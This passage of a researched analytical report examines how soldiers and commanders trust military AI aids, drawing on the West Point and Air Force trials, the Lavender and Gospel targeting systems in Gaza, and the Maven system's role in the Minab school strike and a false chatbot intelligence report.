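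It is also unclear whether other soldiers would do as well as the cadets. Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The paper calls for similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

The two studies are loosely consistent. In the 2022 survey, people's likelihood of changing their answers peaked at an AI background score of about 0.31 and then fell. The cadets averaged 0.41, which is past the peak, while the comparison group averaged 0.25, which is close to it. The cadets may therefore know enough about AI to be past the overconfident stage. But the second study's index gave more weight to factual knowledge and took account of science and engineering degrees, so the scores are not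 strictly comparable. Its model also included only a linear effect of AI background, so it could have missed a curve.

If the curve is real, a short introduction to AI might make some novices more inclined to follow AI uncritically, but neither study tested this. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not teach anyone about AI, so people with a modest background may differ from the rest in other ways.

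The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the text described it as well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The comparison group responded to neither distinction. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as its text does, so the ratio is safer to use than the levels.)

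Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence, meaning that cadets' expectations matched the system's accuracy. They could not have matched in this experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about quality that they had no way to check. Relying on such claims is usually sensible, since a real test record is evidence of a system's quality, but it gives no protection if an adversary alters the system after testing.

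The cadets' attitudes suggest that enthusiasm for AI need not lead to automation bias. They were more likely than the public to think AI has many beneficial uses. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

The experiment did not measure how often people miss things that a machine fails to flag. The cadets had to examine every aircraft and give an answer before any advice arrived, and they could not revise that answer when no advice came. An analyst watching a wide area, by contrast, may look closely only at what the software marks and overlook what it fails to mark. An enemy trying to hide its missile launchers would want the analyst to make this error.

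Answering first without the machine's help may also have made people more independent than they would be at work. In the US Army's Maven system, the analyst reviews images that the software has already marked.

### What current aids get right: the Air Force sprints

The aircraft experiments measured how people respond to advice that the researchers had invented. The US Air Force, by contrast, has tested working AI tools with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. It ran three of these trials in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most of the tools suggested plans for dealing with targets already identified, so their error rates are weak evidence about image recognition.

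Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* covers the April trial. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is the official account for July. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's results for September.

| | April (DASH 1) | July (DASH 2) | September (DASH 3) |
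|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Respond to varied battlefield problems | Choose weapons for identified targets | Plan courses of action across air, space, sea and cyber |
| Published sample | US and Canadian staff, number not given | 7 software teams, about 20 problems | 7 software teams; US, Canadian and British staff, number not given |
| Speed | Decisions 7 times faster with AI | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Under 1 minute, against about 19 |
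| Quality | Machine errors "on par with human error" | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The speed gain was large in every trial, but its exact size is uncertain. In April the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice could explain some of the improvement. AFCEA, a military communications association, quoted the programme's head as saying that the software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone.

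The July figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes come from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that AI was about 400 times faster per plan. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two men may have timed different things.

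In July, the tools made errors that a hurried person could miss. Major General Claude told TWZ that a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, where the sensor would not work well. Such a plan looks complete, and finding the fault takes someone who knows the weapon and has checked the weather. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

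The amount of output makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, about 1,800 would not be. Operators did not have to read them all, because the software ranked its suggestions and often gave reasons for the ranking. Operators most needed to know how often the top suggestion was wrong, but the Air Force's published figures do not include that.

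September's 97% is the most impressive result, but it is the best tool's score, whereas the 48% is typical human performance. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The staff were mostly trained for air operations and had an hour, under deliberate stress, to solve unfamiliar problems involving other forces. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

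Weather was also largely missing from the September software test because the simulation could not fully include it. People announced closed airfields and delays by hand instead. The 97% result is therefore not evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Major General Claude described after the July trial.

Even with those limits, the September figures show that a planner who rejected the best tool's options and used plans that were valid only 48% of the time would usually have done worse. The same planner would have been right to be warier of July's 70% tool. Because the companies remain anonymous, operators elsewhere cannot use the published results to tell which product deserves more trust.

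Operators came to trust the tools more, according to Henley, who wrote for the Air Force's public affairs office. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on. Building on such outputs is sensible if the operator can find the missing 20%. The Air Force has not published how often operators accepted invalid plans or rejected valid ones, so there is no way to tell whether their growing trust was calibrated.

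The 2026 trials have added little public evidence on this point. Henley's official account of a later sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says that the tools freed operators' attention but gives no speeds or error rates. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a follow-on experiment while its data were still being analyzed.

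## Lavender in Gaza, and an experiment that rebuilt such a system

The US Air Force's trials put nobody at risk, but Israel has used AI targeting aids in a real war, in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used these aids comes from anonymous interviews, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the central claims. In an experiment published in July 2026, Israeli military personnel used a copy of such a system while deciding on simulated strikes.

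### What Lavender and Gospel do

Lavender marks people as targets, while Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures. The first detailed account of Lavender was +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call. The investigation relied mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

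They said that Lavender learned from data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looked for those members' characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a later Washington Post investigation, lists some things that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address and phone number, which war forces many civilians to do.

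The army chooses how high a score must be for someone to become a target. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the number changed with the threshold, and that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores.

Gospel combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms, according to The Washington Post. The algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and suggest coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One compares years of satellite images to find small changes in farmland that might indicate a buried rocket launcher, and does a week of an analyst's work in 30 minutes. If an analyst approves a suggestion, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a store of targets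 ready for attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The targeting centre had some 300 soldiers early in the war.

### What analysts had to check

Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. +972 Magazine's sources said this changed for junior militants about two weeks after 7 October. Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. The only remaining check on identity was that the target was a man, which an officer could usually tell from a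 voice on the phone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Civilian casualties were estimated separately.

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database", and that the military used no AI that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict who was one. A longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out a required procedure under which an entry in Lavender is never sufficient by itself. An analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

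The Washington Post and the New York Times later interviewed more people. The Times investigation was *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024).

| | +972 Magazine | The Washington Post | Kingsley | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 6 intelligence officers | More than a dozen people, and documents | More than 100 soldiers and officials, and military records | Official statements |
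| What Lavender is | A program that scores people | A program that scores people | A database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Check on a junior target's identity | That the target was male | One human source instead of two; at times only that the target was male, or nothing | Varied by unit; in some, a Lavender entry was enough | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |
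| Time per target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | From 3 minutes to 5 hours | Not given | Not given |

Much of the disagreement may arise because the IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what their units did. Units probably also differed in their practice. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three said that other units accepted a Lavender entry as confirmation. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The well-known figure of 20 seconds is therefore good evidence of how one officer worked, but it may be far from the average.

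The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

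It is also unclear how long the loosest practice lasted. E., an officer quoted by the magazine, said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, before or around the time others say the army approved Lavender's lists. Another officer said the lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

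### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 people

If the sample was typical of the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked ten per cent of 37,000 people, or 3,700. The reporting does not establish how many of the 37,000 the IDF attacked, so this figure is not a death toll. But one wrong mark could lead to more than one death, because the army often struck marked men at home, and officers told +972 Magazine that they could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

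If staff checked 300 names, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate, from sampling error alone, would be 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The 90% figure is the share of marks that were right, not overall accuracy, and it holds only for the threshold at which staff drew the sample. With 3,700 wrong names among some 2.3 million residents, Lavender wrongly marked about 1 non-militant in 600. If a lower threshold raised this to 1 in 300, the list would contain about 7,400 wrong names. It would also gain some real militants, but the scores are designed so that people with lower ones are less likely to be militants, so the share of wrong names would normally rise. If B. is right that the army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets, nobody could assume that the 90% still applied on those days.

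The result of the check also depended on what counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed civil servants as well as fighters. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted it as correct when the system marked a rescue worker.

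The data also got worse during the war. An intelligence reservist told the London Review of Books that mobile networks were down and that people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes held outdated information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

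B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex could not reveal this, because the officer would hear a man's voice either way. An officer who took longer might have caught the mistake, but only by checking who had the phone.

### Over-trust, or a decision to accept errors

Some of B.'s account fits automation bias. He said that officers made checks at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. But he also trusted a statistical method more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend, and he and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October. That may have been sensible, depending on how often grieving analysts would have been wrong, but nobody has published that figure. The nearest evidence concerns another tool, a language-processing program that an internal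 audit found less accurate than a human officer, according to The Washington Post.

Other officers said their superiors knew about the 10% error rate and decided to use the system anyway. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Another defended this, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to live with some mistaken attacks. If one name in ten is wrong and a commander expects that, the commander's trust is calibrated. The objection is that this error rate is too high for killing people in their homes, and a more accurate view of the machine would not address that.

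The two explanations differ in how much a more sceptical analyst could have changed. In a unit that still required a human source, a sceptic could look for one and drop the target if none turned up. Officers who had been told to treat Lavender's output as an order had much less freedom to reject a target. They were also under pressure to produce targets. Five officers told Kingsley that commanders encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more. The reservist in the London Review of Books said that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began, and that its commander wanted to show success, "so they lowered their standards".

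Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Trust in Lavender cannot explain the new order, which came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. According to a Georgia Tech analysis (2026), lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias.

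Still, the rules could not have had the same effect without the software. Permission to attack every junior militant makes little difference if an army can identify only a few dozen. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, considers the growth in the number of targets that such software allows a deeper risk than automation bias, even when every target is lawful.

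Many in the military doubted the technology. The Washington Post describes an argument among senior officers that began years before the war. Some feared that commanders relied too heavily on the software's predictions, and the audit had shown that some Arabic-language tools missed important slang. Unit 8200 still cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI.

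Many of the people who most needed to judge the software's advice did not know when they were getting it. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew which it was. The military also could not easily learn from its mistakes, because its reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, according to 11 officers who spoke to Kingsley.

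### An experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested whether military personnel defer to a machine in this way. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting aid. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). These participants decided whether to approve strikes, whereas the West Point cadets identified aircraft. In the basic comparison, participants assess intelligence about a simulated target that comes from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

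Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from a human intelligence officer, especially if they expected many civilians to die. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He does not give the size of the gap in his summary, which matters a good deal for how an army should respond.

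The result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but it does not show that they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose participants approved 80% of strikes based on a person's information and 70% of those based on the AI's. They would be warier of the AI but would still approve most of what it proposed, possibly including most of its errors. Such a gap would not prove algorithm aversion either, because some extra caution about software is justified if a commander has good reason to think that analysts understand a target's surroundings better.

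The effect of added detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show what a recommendation rests on, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Yet Dzindolet's students also relied more on an aid after the researchers explained its errors, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Equal approval rates for AI and human intelligence are desirable only if the two are equally reliable. It would be a better sign of success if people who saw the sources rejected more of the wrong recommendations and approved more of the right ones.

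A commenter who summarised the paper under Schneier's post wrote that only the second experiment included the added detail, three pieces of source data for each scenario. If so, the claim that detail closed the gap rests partly on comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants could have contributed. The same commenter noted that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. That finding is relevant to Gaza, where several of +972 Magazine's sources described a mood of revenge. Anger might make an officer readier to approve a strike, whether a person or a machine had proposed it.

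### Survey answers and wartime orders

The experiment has an advantage over the interviews because the researchers could change the source of the intelligence and compare the answers. In Gaza, the software arrived together with a shock, new rules and a shortage of targets, so no number of interviews can isolate its effect. The officers who talked to journalists may also differ from those who didn't, and the three investigations may share some sources.

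But the experiment left out most of what the officers complained about. Nobody shouted at the participants for more targets, and they knew researchers would read their answers, which may have made them more careful. Real deaths might have made them more careful still, since they were most reluctant when they expected high civilian harm. So it is unclear which way a more realistic experiment would move the result.

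A more serious difference is that B. used Lavender repeatedly. He came to rely on it after seeing it get many cases right, and then approved dozens of targets a day. A survey participant using an unfamiliar system is more like B. in his first days, when he still checked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much caution would survive a few weeks of routine use.

The two groups also had different jobs. B. confirmed that a name on a list was a valid target, and someone else estimated the civilian harm. The participants decided whether to strike after seeing the expected deaths. An army could have analysts who approve the machine's identifications with little scrutiny and commanders who are wary of acting on them. That wariness would help only if the commanders knew that a machine was involved, and according to The Washington Post, they often did not. A fixed allowance of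 15 or 20 civilian deaths would further weaken the effect of that wariness, because it settles in advance much of the question that made the participants most hesitant.

On this evidence, orders and quotas explain more of what happened in Gaza than a general readiness to believe machines, although B.'s account suggests that routine use made some officers less cautious. The findings on explanations need a similar qualification. Gospel's analysts could already see the information behind a prediction, but by the officers' account, many lacked the time to read it or any requirement to do so.

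The IDF could settle much of this if it kept records showing what share of Lavender's names each unit rejected and whether that share fell over time. The army believed that 10% of the list was wrong, so a unit that rejected about one name in ten may have been doing the checks the IDF describes, while a unit that rejected almost none was not checking in any useful sense.

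## Maven in the Iran war: two failures of data and checking in 2026

The United States faced the same conflict between speed and checking when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned many of their strikes with the Maven Smart System, and on the first day they hit a primary school. That spring, a chatbot's mistake almost led them to board a Chinese ship. Nobody has reported that an adversary was involved in either case, so neither directly tests the Air Force's prediction about a compromise. But both show how false information can get past trained staff, and what a military does with its AI afterwards.

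### What Maven does

Maven, software made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Terrill reported in Military Times that the inputs include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

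The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, the corps needed 20 people using Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. That comparison measures labour saved but does not measure how many of the targets were right.

A commander still approves the strikes after the usual reviews. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Maven is used between the original intelligence and the later reviews, which means many reviewers see a target only after it has been entered in the software.

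Defense officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign. That averages about one target every three minutes, but people may have spent longer on each one, because many worked at once and Centcom had built up its list of fixed targets over decades.

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the software may have improved a good deal since. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, whereas the school in Iran was on a target list because of an old database entry.

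### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, whereas Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total and adds that the local prosecutor later counted 156. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) has the clearest breakdown of the 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International also counted 156 deaths. Bloomberg reported at least 123 children killed, slightly more than the 120 pupils in ABC Color's breakdown.

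The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American. But in March the military's own investigators had reached a preliminary finding that US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once been part of that base, and Centcom officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

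Most of the later detail comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, both summarise CNN's main report. Together, these accounts describe a series of missed chances to correct the record:

| When | Chance to catch the error | What happened |
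|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance | The target database still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site | The analyst's software had no link to the target database |
| After 2019 | Analysts reviewed the building several more times | Nobody corrected the entry |
| Before the war | Analysts updated old target records | They started with mobile and more dangerous targets, and left many fixed sites unverified |
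| Before the war | Alerts in the targeting systems marked some records as out of date | Commanders approved some of those targets anyway |
| Before the war | Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have examined the site | None of them did |

The analyst may not have identified the building as a school in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes remarks about "changes at the site", and only the summary above the article calls them a warning that it had become a school. This affects how much the missing link mattered. A note identifying the building as a school should have led to its removal from the list, while a note about new walls would have helped only if someone had followed it up.

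The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database's automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had already pointed out long-standing faults in the database. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

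Staff cuts removed another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. If a basic review takes an hour, ten people working ten-hour days would need ten days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need 100. Officials told Bloomberg that leaving the team out of the planning was also deliberate. They were unsure whether its review would have raised doubts about the school, though a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and play markings that would have given a reviewer a good chance of raising them.

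A commander could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom asked for it.

### What AI contributed to the error

The false label came from people and was already years old when someone entered it into Maven. No public evidence suggests that an AI model classified the school as a military building.

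Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry nevertheless said Maven played a part in what happened. Staff loaded the site into the software with its old label, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials said some Centcom personnel relied on it too much because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

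It is also unknown how far the software's ranking moved the school up the list. Planners already wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces early, and the database described the site as one of their facilities, so a person sorting the same records by hand might well have chosen it too. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them.

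Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed only people. They said analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible, but someone would have had to ask AI to check. Reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. We don't know whether anyone asked for this at Minab, and a reviewer who saw nothing odd would have had no reason to.

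Albergotti was also writing in March, six months before officials described the over-reliance on Maven. The two accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and others didn't check for it because they thought the software would.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying this, but people familiar with its contracts also told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Some users may therefore have relied on a data check that nobody had built, even if Maven did everything Palantir promised.

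In Lee and See's terms, those users' trust had poor functional specificity. They had good reason to trust Maven to assemble a list quickly, but that did not show it would flag a ten-year-old record. They missed what the machine failed to flag, a kind of automation bias that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned of in July and that the West Point experiment did not measure.

CNN's account points to a different failure. Its sources said that alerts about outdated records were visible and that senior commanders set them aside, for "expediency" according to two of the sources. A commander who does that is knowingly taking a risk rather than trusting a machine too much. Israeli officers did the same when they accepted a 10% error rate from Lavender.

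Both accounts could be true of different people. The databases that feed the target lists carried the alerts, and nobody has said publicly whether those alerts also appeared in Maven. If they did not, staff who worked mainly in Maven would have seen nothing to suggest that an entry was old, while their commanders knew that many records were.

The strike might have happened without Maven, since the entry would still have been wrong and the White House would still have wanted an overwhelming first day. Armies made such mistakes long before they had this software, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But if people had spent several hours working on the list by hand, someone would have had more time to look at a recent picture. Armed forces have a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software they use.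 A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done so, a failure that in its view "went beyond negligence".

### The Chinese ship

The information about Minab had once been correct. In the case of the ship, the claim seems to have been false from the start.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the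 finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

The military planned for armed personnel to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials called off the operation. According to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, one of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, since a boarding doesn't have to lead to shooting, but armed Americans would have been seizing control of a Chinese vessel during another war.

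CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The tool may have been a commercial or government product, and no published account connects it with Maven. The case is relevant here because the chatbot's answer went into the same kind of intelligence that commanders use for targeting.

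The standard format probably made the claim more convincing. When people write such reports, a finished one is a sign that an analyst has read the sources, weighed them and chosen words to convey how certain the conclusion is. Readers at other headquarters cannot repeat this work, and many may not have access to the intercepts, so they reasonably take the report as evidence that someone has done it. But a language model can produce the same headings and measured tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the content. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, more readers might have asked where it came from.

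The second use of AI also added no evidence. Unlike an independent second sensor, a program that rewrites a claim only repeats it. If several offices then quote the report, a commander may think that several sources agree when they all rely on a single chatbot answer.

Such a claim needed unusually strong evidence, because hardly any ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 did, and a chatbot flagged every one of them but also flagged one in 1,000 innocent ships, about ten of every eleven flagged ships would be innocent. An analyst who had found the chatbot reliable on everyday questions could easily trust it too much on this question.

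The accounts differ slightly on what stopped the operation. NDTV reports that officials determined the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, while Engadget reports that they found out AI had generated the claim. If Engadget is right, a line at the top of the report saying how the analyst had produced it might have stopped the plan much earlier. Senior Israeli commanders also did not know how their own intelligence reports had been produced, according to The Washington Post. Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such AI tools produce.

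People caught this error, though late. A boarding takes time to arrange and concerns one ship, so officials had a reason and an opportunity to look again. The school, by contrast, was one of more than a thousand targets on a single day, and a missile strike cannot be undone.

### What changed after the failures

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Centcom also tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The military thus responded to misplaced reliance on Maven partly by having it run checks that some staff had wrongly assumed it already ran.

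The new functions could help a great deal, because software can compare every fixed target with recent images and public maps, a dull job that people had failed to do for years. But nobody has published what share of outdated records the functions find. The benefit also depends on whether analysts keep checking records themselves. If the software catches 80% of outdated records, and analysts who used to catch 80% stop checking, 20% still get through, as before. If the analysts keep checking, and their misses are independent of the software's, only about 4% get through.

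Operators have had little chance to learn from the inquiry what failed, so they can hardly adjust their trust accordingly. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted the findings in April. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that Centcom then "locked down" what service members had said in interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it. CNN's sources thought that commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the material to avoid mistakes. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from the need to investigate further failures that went back years.

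Congress has mostly asked for information. In March, more than 120 Democratic members questioned Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes, and in April a group of senators asked whether AI had helped to develop the targets. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike and a plan to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The report was still unpublished in late July. Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

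The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. That deadline is weak because it starts only when the report is complete, and officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

The public response to the ship has been even more limited. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, had issued a statement when the story came out, and no one has announced a change in how analysts may use chatbots.

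### Why more users do not mean more trust

Maven grew from 20,000 active users in 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco and to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In March, the month after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. On 1 October, a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Previously, only certain Marine commands could use it, and only on one secret network.

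Senior officials present this as enthusiasm. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, said "everybody wants this". The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and spoke of "magic on the battlefield". Both men are responsible for promoting such technology, and neither was describing how analysts check a target.

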